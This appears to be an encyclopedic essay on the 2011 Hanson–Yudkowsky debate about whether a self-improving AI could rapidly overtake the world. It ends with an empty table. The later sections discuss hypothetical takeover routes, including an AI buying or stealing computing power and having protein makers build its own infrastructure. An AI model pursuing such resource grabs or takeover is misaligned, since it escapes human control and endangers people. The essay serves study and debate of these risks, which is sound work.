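# The 2011 Hanson–Yudkowsky Debate on AI Takeoff at Jane Street Capital

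## The speakers, the motion and the audience vote

On 29 June 2011 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of machine intelligence before an audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. Both expected machines to overtake people, but they disagreed about how widely the new ability would be spread. Yudkowsky expected a single project to build a system that could improve itself, and thought it might outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. Such a rapid, local jump is called "foom". Hanson expected machine intelligence to grow across the whole economy, in many firms and laboratories that trade with and copy one another and mostly fail to keep their secrets.

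### The speakers and their earlier exchange

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He had trained in physics and philosophy, spent nine years as a computer researcher, and was an early advocate of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, a research group that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It focused mainly on "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose values fit with human ones. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky joked that the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions" would have been a better name, because "singularity" had since acquired so many incompatible meanings.

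The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better one, which can design a better one still. Yudkowsky told the audience that people could in principle be part of this process, if users of brain-computer interfaces designed the next generation of interfaces, but that an AI rewriting its own source code would probably be the purest and fastest form. Recursive self-improvement is the general term for a process in which an AI's gains make it better at producing further gains. It does not require technology as a whole to be speeding up. Yudkowsky had no strong view on whether progress had been accelerating, and mentioned that the institute's president and its largest donor, Peter Thiel, thought it obviously had not.

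Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about AI since at least 1998. In *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered an email in which Hanson argued that if AI rested on half a dozen big insights, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. In November and December 2008 they argued in more than fifty posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Hanson reasoned from economists' studies of innovation and growth, while Yudkowsky reasoned from a theory of how natural selection and human thought search for good designs, and they finished without agreeing.

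Those posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), an ebook by Hanson and Yudkowsky that also contains the Jane Street transcript. In a post of 18 November 2008, Hanson gave a chance below 1% that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". The writer Kaj Sotala's summary for the ebook presents the second figure as Yudkowsky's own estimate, but it came from Hanson's reading of him. They disagreed less sharply about which kind of AI would come first. Hanson thought it would probably be whole-brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model made by scanning a particular human brain and reproducing how it works. Yudkowsky expected AI that programmers write directly. He also cared less about the exact speed than the word "foom" suggests. Near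 the end of the exchange, he wrote that a takeoff lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week.

### What the audience voted on

Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and Hanson against it. Yudkowsky said on stage that he had forgotten its exact wording, and Hanson gave it from memory as "intelligence-explosion first movers will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world" than the leaders of the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. Yudkowsky said he remembered it the same way. A first mover here is the person, place or project that first has a new technology.

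A few days later, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) worded the motion more strongly. In this version the first movers "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". The word "much" makes the motion harder for Yudkowsky's side to defend, and Hanson had not included it when he recited the motion to the audience. The moderator explained a vote in favour as believing that the first movers would gain a large lead relative to those of the earlier revolutions, which falls between the two wordings.

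Under either wording, voters had to judge whether the leaders in AI would end up with a larger share of their world than early farmers or early industrial regions had of theirs. Hanson counts three growth transitions in history, which are sudden and lasting rises in the growth rate of human capacity. They came with the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. The motion leaves out the arrival of humans, in which the newcomers displaced their rivals most completely and which Yudkowsky considered the better guide to AI.

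That is much less than foom. A handful of companies might hold a larger share of the world's wealth and power than the first industrial regions did, but still less than half. Somebody who expected this could vote with Yudkowsky while agreeing with Hanson that a lone AI was very unlikely to take over the world. Yudkowsky tried to simplify the two sides by labeling them "highly centralized" and "highly decentralized", and Hanson pointed out there was a middle ground. The vote is therefore a poor measure of how many people in the room believed in foom.

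### The opening statements

The format was loose, and the debate lasted about ninety minutes. Each man had about five minutes to open. They then questioned each other, took questions from the audience and made short closing statements.

Yudkowsky went first and spent most of his time on Good's idea and on why intelligence differs from other technologies. He argued that intelligence produces technology, so a change to it should have effects all the way down the causal chain. He then described a scenario he called "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he cheerfully said he had stolen. A small programming team, much like those of 2011, finds some new deep insights and combines them with other scientists' published work. It works in private for a while and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, which leads to an intelligence explosion. He finished by calling Hanson the strongest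 critic of this picture, with no obvious second.

Hanson answered that the debate was really about where innovation comes from. In the basement scenario, a machine that can hardly do anything at first soon outcompetes everyone else on Earth combined. He compared this to the fictional Captain Nemo, who invents a whole submarine technology with a few companions on an island. Real inventions, he said, come from many places and mostly in small pieces. Even the regions that led the industrial revolution needed a large economy around them and could not stop others from copying them.

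In those five minutes Hanson also conceded that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody ought to be working on that chance, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. He said, "My only dispute is the perceptions of probability." Later in the discussion he agreed that machines would eventually hold most of the world's intelligence, because people can copy them and make them run faster. He thought it quite likely that they would also speed up economic growth, perhaps greatly. And he accepted that a box somewhere that was vastly smarter than any million people would be a serious problem. But he complained that the basement story drew attention away from other disruptive possibilities, including emulations, because it "looks so sexy".

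Yudkowsky found it embarrassing that he and Hanson still disagreed. Both men knew a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which says that two rational agents cannot keep holding different estimates of a probability if they know each other's estimates and know that they know them. By that standard, at least one of the two men was reasoning badly. The statistician Olle Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, was not persuaded, because Aumann's proof assumes that the agents start from the same prior, meaning the same beliefs before any evidence, and nobody has been able to say which prior is correct. Two careful people with different priors can look at the same evidence and still disagree.

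### Reading the vote

Audience members voted on paper before the debate and again at the end. The moderator called the result a "highly unscientific tally with a number of problems", and announced these figures:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (Yudkowsky) | 45 (52.9%) | 32 (49.2%) | −13 |
| Against (Hanson) | 40 (47.1%) | 33 (50.8%) | −7 |
| Total | 85 | 65 | −20 |

On that basis, the moderator declared Hanson the winner. But the "for" share fell by less than four percentage points, while the total number of votes fell by almost a quarter. The moderator attributed the missing votes to many more people being undecided, though some people may also have left early.

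The totals do not show who changed sides. Perhaps nobody did, and thirteen supporters and seven opponents of the motion simply became unsure, which would give the result of 32 to 33. At the other extreme, everyone who voted twice could have switched, with 33 of the original supporters going over to Hanson, 32 of the original opponents going over to Yudkowsky, and the remaining twenty dropping out. That would also give 32 to 33. Only a count that matched each person's first vote to the second could distinguish these cases, and the moderator announced no such count. The uneven loss is not very informative either. If both sides had lost voters at the same rate, Yudkowsky's would have lost ten or eleven of the twenty and Hanson's nine or ten, which is only two or three people away from the actual figures. The votes also seem to have come in before the closing statements, since the moderator already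 had the results when inviting the speakers to sum up.

Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that his "win" probably said little about him, because contrarians usually "win" such debates. His other example was a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, where he narrowed the vote against him from 42–10 to 25–20. His explanation fits that debate better than this one, because about four fifths of the voters there started out against him, while the Jane Street audience was close to evenly split from the beginning.

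### Early reactions

Readers of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had moved to after Overcoming Bias, discussed the vote in a thread titled *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. One pointed out that the change in the margin, from five behind to one ahead, was much smaller than the number of missing votes, and doubted that anybody could name a winner. Another saw the rise in undecided voters as a good sign, reasoning that people had arrived with firmer opinions than the evidence supported and had now heard the other side for the first time.

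One listener in the comment thread found Hanson "hugely more effective" and thought this might be because he restated Yudkowsky's argument before answering it, which Yudkowsky seldom did in return. The same listener said they had been less sympathetic to Yudkowsky beforehand. Another explanation in the thread was that Hanson is much louder on the recording, probably because of where the microphone stood. Someone else, who had needed at least twenty hours to read the 2008 posts, doubted that ninety minutes was enough for the subject. The wording of the motion caused trouble in the thread too. One commenter thought the motion was obviously true because Google and Facebook already controlled more of the world than any early farmer or industrialist had. Others replied that those companies were not first movers in anything on the scale of farming or industry.

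Two longer responses appeared when the ebook came out in 2013. Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book but did not claim to know who was right. He attributed much of the dispute to the debaters' styles of reasoning, with Hanson tending to extend past trends and Yudkowsky reasoning from mechanisms to things nobody has seen yet. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and from many places. He was surprised that Hanson, like Yudkowsky, considered it plausible.

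### The date and the surviving records

The debate took place on Wednesday 29 June 2011, though some sources have the date wrong. In a post of 3 July, Hanson placed it on "Wednesday", and the heading of the full transcript is dated 29 June. The LessWrong Wiki's page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists it as Wednesday 30 June, but 30 June was a Thursday that year.

Audio and video recordings survive, as does a *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, which Chris Hallquist made while working on an article about the nature of intelligence. It covers mostly Yudkowsky's remarks, with time stamps, and needs some care because one passage contradicts the full transcript. Hallquist has Yudkowsky say that the brain probably involves a thousand deep mathematical insights, but in the full transcript Yudkowsky says one cannot claim this. A few sentences later, in both versions,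 he guesses that about ten more insights are needed.

The full transcript is on pages 431 to 492 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook, which MIRI published for free. The book also includes the 2008 posts with some of the authors' comments, two later posts by Hanson on the debate, Sotala's summary of both the written and the spoken exchange, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report in which Yudkowsky restated his case.

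## Whether a mind's power comes from its design or its knowledge

Hanson told the Jane Street audience that the dispute was partly about architecture versus content. Architecture is the general structure that lets a mind learn and grow, and content is the specific knowledge, routines and strategies it has built up. The distinction matters to the basement scenario because a small team might find a better architecture but would struggle to gather a civilization's worth of content alone.

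In his 3 July post, reprinted in his and Yudkowsky's ebook, Hanson lists six reasons he attributes to Yudkowsky for expecting that powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered. He answers each one and adds five reasons of his own for thinking such insights are rare.

### The case for architecture

In the debate, Yudkowsky started from the argument that evolution is a simple and very slow process and that the genome it produced is small. He put human DNA at 750 megabytes and thought at least 90% of it was junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body. The cerebral cortex has fifty-two major areas on each side. He concluded that the brain is not very complicated compared with Windows Vista. Hanson replied that people who compare the brain with other systems usually call it the most complicated one known. They were partly describing different things. A genome limits how much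 design a newborn brain can contain, but an adult brain also holds decades of learning, which doesn't have to fit into 75 megabytes.

Yudkowsky cited chimpanzees as evidence that design matters most. The human and chimp lines split about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have built complex new machinery since. Brain scans show nearly the same areas in both species, some of them larger in humans. Yet chimps do no science, although they have other skills, like fishing for ants with a branch. He also argued that people might underrate architecture because every ally or competitor they have ever met has had the same basic brain. In a sexually reproducing species, complex machinery has to spread piece by piece until everybody has it, because a mechanism that needs ten genes, each carried by half the population, comes together in only about one individual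 in a thousand (0.5 to the tenth power).

Two of the six reasons concern chimps, and Hanson answered both by pointing to social life. In his view, humans pulled ahead because they gained culture. Language let them pass on insights precisely, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for what they learned. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, he argued, so no big change in the brain is needed to explain why only one species pulled ahead. He explained the absence of chimps from laboratories by saying that people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species, and that most animals refuse orders they are clever enough to understand. Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimps would make good scientists. Hanson said that many roles even in scientific labs do not require much intelligence, which does not really answer the question. Disobedience might explain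 why nobody employs chimps as cleaners, but it does not explain why Kanzi, an ape who picked up human skills by watching people teach his mother, never discovered anything.

Hanson had a stronger argument when he asked how many such steps there could be. He granted that something, perhaps architectural, had happened to humans once, but he argued that a box that starts out knowing hardly anything would need a series of such advantages to beat everybody else. He said the rest of humanity would still outcompete an isolated group of forest dwellers with somewhat better brains, because of everything it has built up. Yudkowsky thought a single step might be enough, since the human one had cut the time needed to produce new content from millions of years to hours.

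The common factor in intelligence tests was another of the six. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and Yudkowsky took this as weak evidence that intelligence is not a loose collection of talents. He guessed that a trading firm would drop in the rankings if its staff were thirty IQ points lower, and thirty points is tiny compared with a change to the brain's machinery. Hanson offered other explanations for the correlation. People who are clever in different ways may have children together, one ability may support another, or brains may differ in some overall chemical resource. None of these gives clever people a structure that others lack. Yudkowsky's own argument about genes also implies that nearly everybody has the same machinery. The common factor is therefore poor evidence for undiscovered architectures.

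Yudkowsky gave science as an example of a general method. Biologists and chemists both rely on experiment, and each field developed its special skills quickly once people had the core idea. He said Hanson could be right only if there was "no master trick to learning or producing content". Hanson answered that people had probably tried something like science many times before, in communities too small to sustain it, and that its arrival didn't change anyone's brain. That seems correct, but science still sped up discovery in many fields at once, and Yudkowsky expected a better mind to have that kind of effect.

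The last two reasons carried less weight. People make systematic errors in reasoning, such as when they choose which cards to turn over to test a simple rule, and Yudkowsky inferred that there was plenty of room for better designs. Hanson replied that every mind has to trade accuracy against speed and resources, and that these errors may do little harm in ordinary decisions. Yudkowsky also observed that researchers who wanted to build general AI concentrated on architectures and shared little content. Hanson replied that they were a small community and that most AI researchers spent their time collecting small insights.

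Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights were missing, each the size of Judea Pearl's account of causality. He based this on reading textbooks and comparing what cognitive scientists already understood with what they did not. "Definitely not one," he added. A few minutes later, Hanson said that the basement scenario needed many powerful architectural insights, and Yudkowsky replied that "you just need one or two". The figures are consistent if the whole field still has to find ten insights but a single team needs only one or two that its rivals lack. Late in the debate he suggested something similar, with five insights held privately and "the other ten insights or whatever" published by industry. But he never explained how the numbers were related, and he admitted that the estimate was mostly intuition.

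### The case for content

Hanson compared a mind to New York City. He predicted that if somebody built a new city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes, few people would move there, because New York is valuable for the many people in it and the many specific things they do. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. Each comparison assumes its conclusion, since the question is whether a mind resembles a city or a car.

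Hanson's five written reasons give his side more support. Economists who study innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements. Locomotives, for example, became faster and more efficient through a long series of small steps. Innovations of wide scope are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them, and intelligence has about the widest scope possible. Yudkowsky accepted this pattern for a superintelligence after its first rounds of self-improvement, but expected very large insights at the beginning. Hanson also appealed to the three growth transitions, which were the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. Each raised the rate at which the world's capacity to support people grew, rather than immediately raising the capacity itself, and he thought this happened mainly because innovations spread better.

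His other reasons were about AI itself. Older researchers tended to see new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. Most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and recent ones depended a lot on combining many small contributions, as in Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February.

The remaining reason was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. Hanson said that Yudkowsky respected its architecture more than that of any other AI system. Eurisko improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge and moved on to Cyc, a huge database of facts about the world, written by hand in logical notation. Yudkowsky considered Cyc a test that Hanson's theory had failed, because Lenat had put in the knowledge and Cyc did not seem to work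 even as well as Eurisko. Hanson answered that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough. In his July post, he also acknowledged that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

Neither Eurisko nor Cyc does much to settle the question. Eurisko could have stalled because it lacked knowledge or because its design was poor. Cyc's failure is evidence against storing knowledge as hand-written logic, but it would be evidence against the importance of knowledge in general only if Cyc contained the sort of knowledge people think with, which Yudkowsky denied. In 2008 he had proposed replacing all the English names in an AI with random strings to see what it could still do, and he thought Cyc might still be able to count.

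### Whether the dispute is only about words

Hanson said at one point that if architecture came in "a million little pieces", it was in effect content. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "content" means. If it means anything that comes in small pieces, then a mind made powerful by a million small design improvements gets its power from content, even if nobody has added any facts to it.

In his post, Hanson describes the remaining disagreement as a question of how "chunky" the undiscovered insights are. If a few large ones account for most of the progress still needed to build a powerful mind, ability should rise in jumps, and one team could hold the decisive insight for a while. If there are many thousands, ability should rise more smoothly, and no team is likely to have more than a small share. This reasoning applies whether the insights are facts or lines of code.

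Even if a mind needs an enormous amount of knowledge, its power might still appear suddenly, because that knowledge can arrive all at once. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would absorb much of the internet very quickly once its design was good enough. Hanson conceded a similar case with brain emulations. He said that an emulation that is almost right does not work at all, and that once it works, it has everything that was in the person's head.

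### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Hanson and Yudkowsky had a new case to argue about, AlphaGo Zero. This program, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days and was simpler than the earlier AlphaGo, with one neural network instead of two.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, the need for accumulated human knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains, but DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and produced a stronger player. He also noted how fast this happened, since no program had come close to beating a professional two years earlier. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that he himself would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

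Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people on particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He said that most problems still require complicated combinations of tools, and he doubted that any single new tool would supply everything still missing. He suggested looking instead at how complex the strongest and broadest systems turn out to be.

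AlphaGo Zero's result owes much to Go itself. The rules describe the game completely, so a program can generate as much experience as it needs. AlphaGo Zero shows that a good design can replace human knowledge under those conditions. No complete set of rules covers most of what people know about medicine or running a company.

### Why language models divide the question

Large language models are much closer to the broad systems that Hanson had in mind. Most of them use the transformer, a general neural network design that computes how the words in a passage relate to one another. A single network learns law, cooking and programming by predicting the next word across an enormous quantity of text, without engineers building a separate part for each subject. That looks like a success for a simple, general architecture, but an untrained transformer can do nothing useful, and most of the text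 used to train it is human writing. In 2011 Hanson said that machines would somehow have to inherit what is in people's heads, and training on human writing is one way of doing that.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described language models very well in advance. Zack M. Davis, commenting on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), quoted Hanson's prediction that AIs would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky imagined an AI in a basement that would read the internet, but only after a few key insights had made it intelligent. Language models become capable through the reading itself, using text that people choose and hardware that people pay for.

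### Scoring the predictions

The blogger 1a3orn made the most systematic attempt to compare the two records. For *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), 1a3orn went through the ebook, choosing a single document to limit cherry-picking, and kept only predictions on which strong evidence had appeared since 2008. The test was which of the two a believer would have been more surprised to have trusted. These were the verdicts, apart from two on sharing between projects, which also went to Hanson:

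| Yudkowsky's position, as 1a3orn worded it | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky clearly right |
| AI comes before brain emulations | Yudkowsky ahead, but both were very unsure about dates |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson clearly right |
| Human content matters little with the right architecture | Unclear, leaning to Hanson if language models are the path to general AI |
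| A few big insights are enough | Hanson ahead, unless "few insights" means a simple design |

The verdict on computing power mattered most to the overall result. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used to train AI doubled about every six months, and most advances depended on it. Yudkowsky's view gave little reason to expect this, though he could still be right about what is possible in principle. He has since said that progress needed so much hardware because of researchers' cognitive limitations.

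On this question, 1a3orn counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for Yudkowsky and later systems as evidence for Hanson. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a computer game in which players see only part of what is happening, needed human games to get started. The paper on Google's language model PaLM 2 lists eighteen authors for its data section, more than for architecture. Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better, and considered anything from a tie to a much clearer win for Hanson defensible.

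Yudkowsky had already claimed the opposite. In an exchange with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, he said that he "came off better than Robin Hanson" in light of later history, and that AlphaGo was a surprise on Hanson's view. Christiano partly agreed. In the discussion under Jotto999's post, he thought Yudkowsky looked better on the importance of AI and on general methods versus specialised engineering, but that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008, now that the leading projects cost billions of dollars.

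Jotto999 objected to the whole exercise because neither debater had given probabilities for clearly defined events that others could score. Davis thought that explaining afterwards why one's views were "less surprised" was not much harder than rationalising them in the first place. The same objection applies to 1a3orn's test. One reader of the review remarked that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out, it may have been astrology all along. Memory is another difficulty. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", as a hint that intelligence is general, but 1a3orn searched the ebook for this argument and could not find it.

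Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one proper bet, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two, which is weak evidence, and Hanson took no part in the bet.

### Where the gains have come from

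1a3orn based the verdict on big and small insights partly on a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Researchers have since produced better measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names computing power, algorithms and data as the three drivers of progress. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and datasets have grown about two and a half times a year. A 2024 study estimated the yearly gain from algorithms at roughly two to six times.

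Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. The top models' training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over that period, while algorithmic progress shared across the field contributed a factor of 7.5. These figures fit well with Hanson's 2011 claim that superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", but they don't separate mental content from computational resources. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of words or word pieces in its training text, so training a model of the same size on twice as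 much text also doubles its compute.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a contest to train the best language model with fixed computing power. Entrants had under ten minutes on eight processors, and everything had to fit into 16 megabytes. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed more than 2,000 submissions and 84 techniques. The best verified score, measured as the number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, fell 13.6% in about six weeks, from 1.2244 to 1.058, although single techniques rarely gave more than 1%. Most techniques helped less among entries that were already strong. The only one that clearly kept its value was a decades-old method, blending in statistics on short sequences of text. These results closely match the pattern Hanson described, but ten minutes of training may be too little to reveal a large idea.

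That possibility matters because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains from some algorithmic changes depend on computing power. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes tested in the paper gave less than a twofold gain, and because the gains overlapped, the combined gain was 7.9 times rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying them. Two changes became more valuable as computing power grew. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, to transformers. The other was a rule for increasing model size and training data in equal proportion.

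At 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the first improved efficiency by a factor of 352 and the second by 3.7, out of a total of 3,360. These factors multiply, so their shares must be compared on a logarithmic scale: log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88. On that scale, the two ideas account for 88% of the gain the researchers could reconstruct. This supports Yudkowsky's belief in a few large insights, but not his scenario of a small team in a basement making a sudden leap. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8 times to 29 times as the researchers demanded better performance, and the figure of 352 extrapolates far beyond those results. A small team that discovered such an idea would see only a modest improvement until it could afford much more hardware.

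The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and did not compare datasets. Their total is also smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and better data could explain part of the gap. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han argued in September 2026 that progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from its main body of text, comes mostly from data. If they are right, content contributes more to progress than the study's results suggest.

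## How much a machine could gain by improving itself

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept conflating two questions, "Does that potential exist?" and "Is that potential centralized?" Somebody can believe that a vastly better mind is possible and still expect many projects to reach it at about the same time. On the first question, Hanson agreed that a box the size of a brain could be vastly more powerful than a brain. A listener asked whether a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future would be enough to take over the world today, and Hanson had no doubt that it would. Yudkowsky held up his phone and asked if something that small would be enough. "Probably," said Hanson. They still disagreed about how a machine would become that powerful, and whether improving itself would take it most of the way in a short time.

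### The feedback loop

Hanson gave the clearest account of the loop in his post of 3 July 2011, although he thought the scenario very unlikely. It assumes that many powerful insights into thinking remain undiscovered, and that people could not use them directly because each requires a brain with a different structure. One team finds such an insight and builds an AI around it. The AI can then search for more insights more efficiently than all the teams that share their results combined. Each time it finds one, it redesigns itself to use it and searches faster. Eventually it becomes so good at thinking in general that it learns specific facts and skills faster than the rest of the world, and a few weeks later it knows more than everybody else combined. Hanson added that one extremely powerful insight might do all this in a single step.

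On stage, Hanson asked what the machine would be improving about itself. He doubted that anything could be "smart in the abstract" without being smart about something specific, and pointed out that most employees are useful because they have learned a particular job. If he is right, a machine could become much better at redesigning itself but remain mediocre at chemistry or trading.

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about a real attempt at recursive improvement. The computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help their makers build better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson observed that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: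 Insufficiently Recursive" that a better mouse leaves its user's brain unchanged, whereas an AI could change the system that does the inventing.

### What a machine has that a brain lacks

Yudkowsky named several advantages an AI would have over people. Its processor would be much faster than a neuron. It could read and rewrite every part of itself, run controlled experiments to find out which of its mental processes work better, and copy those into new code. It could also buy or steal computing power.

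The last advantage was size. Yudkowsky said that four chimps have about as much brain between them as one person, yet are no match for that person. People can only join their brains together by talking, and he thought this worked badly, because doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers but not the amount of progress. An AI could instead use extra hardware to become one larger mind.

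Yudkowsky made two arithmetic errors about speed. He compared a laptop running at two billion cycles a second with a brain running at two hundred and called the difference a millionfold, but the ratio is ten million. He correctly said that a millionfold speedup would reduce a year to about 31 seconds, but he also said it would reduce the time since Socrates to eight hours. Socrates died in 399 BC, some 2,410 years before the debate, so the correct figure is about 21 hours. At a ten-millionfold speedup, it would be about two hours.

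Neither error affects the argument, since two hours and 21 hours are both absurdly short for all of that history. A bigger problem is that a processor cycle is not equivalent to a thought, because billions of neurons work at the same time and a processor may need an enormous number of cycles to do what they do in one. A listener asked what would happen if the first artificial brain ran at a billionth of human speed. Yudkowsky replied that the first emulation might run a thousand times slower than a person or a thousand times faster, depending on how cheap computers were by then. He hoped to build something so unlike a brain that no single speed would describe it. It would do arithmetic far faster than people from the start, but might do science more slowly at first.

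Hanson thought history had already tested the idea. Decades of computer use had not greatly changed the growth rate of the economy, because innovation depends more on having good ideas and trying them out in the right places. Yudkowsky answered that those computers had been running spreadsheets, not the brain's algorithm. He was right that this was a weak test. Those computers could not do research, so their effect on growth does not show what automated research would do. Hanson also replied that every team can use fast chips and editable code, so these give no team an edge. This is a good argument about who gets ahead, but it does not reduce how much machines could gain in total.

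### Factories, markets and other slow things

An audience member raised a more practical difficulty. A machine trying to get all the money on the world's exchanges would have to trade at the exchanges' speed. One trying to win a war would need mines and factories, and a tank factory takes a long time to build however fast the machine thinks.

Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine two aliens watching the first humans. One argues that intelligence will do these creatures little good because their brains can't control their ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, so they can't decide to grow new limbs or spit venom. But humans built factories without controlling their ribosomes, and did so far faster than evolution had built the ribosomes. He thought an AI might likewise build its own infrastructure instead of waiting for ours. For example, an AI that understood proteins well enough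 could begin by emailing designs to one of the companies that would make proteins to order and return them within 72 hours.

The comparison shows that a new kind of mind may find a way around old bottlenecks, but it gives little indication of how many days this would take. At a millionfold speedup, 72 hours would feel like about 8,200 years. Yudkowsky used this figure to show how long three days would be for such a machine, but that is also a very long wait for one result. If the work needed a hundred three-day rounds of trial and error, it would take 300 days, however clever the machine was. The total time depends more on the number of rounds than on the speed of thought, and nobody in the room had an estimate of that number. Hanson said he agreed with Yudkowsky's answer to the listener but wanted to know how a machine would get so much mental capacity in the first place.

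### Returns on thinking

Two years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the question into one about returns on investment. If a mind works on improving its own thinking, how much does it improve, and how much does that add to the next round? He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had used the name "proportionality thesis" for the key assumption that a given increase in intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design.

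Yudkowsky compared a self-improving machine to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. It grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Enrico Fermi's team let k reach 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

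He described three cases for AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Work w might yield an improvement of only log(w), and reinvesting that yields log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so the gains stop almost at once. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually adds to the world's research, and the economy's doubling time falls to between a month and a year, as Hanson predicted for emulations. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 on short timescales, because the AI can rewrite its software or get hold of existing computers without waiting for new chip factories.

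Yudkowsky's main evidence for the third case was evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not seem to become exponentially harder to produce. He also noted that people achieved all their growth since farming without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. But the brains that evolution produced did not design their successors. The fossil record is therefore some evidence that better designs were within reach, but not of how quickly a self-improving designer would find them.

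### When growth speeds up

Economists' models of research now give the question a more exact form. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by the useful work it gets from a given amount of hardware, and let E be research effort. The growth rate of S is proportional to E^λ × S^(−β). λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Yudkowsky's remark about twice as many researchers was in effect a claim that λ is below 1 for people. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With effort fixed, each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β.

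Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Better software means more research from the same machines, so E rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). If the first doubling of S takes a year, the next ones take this long, in months:

| Values | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
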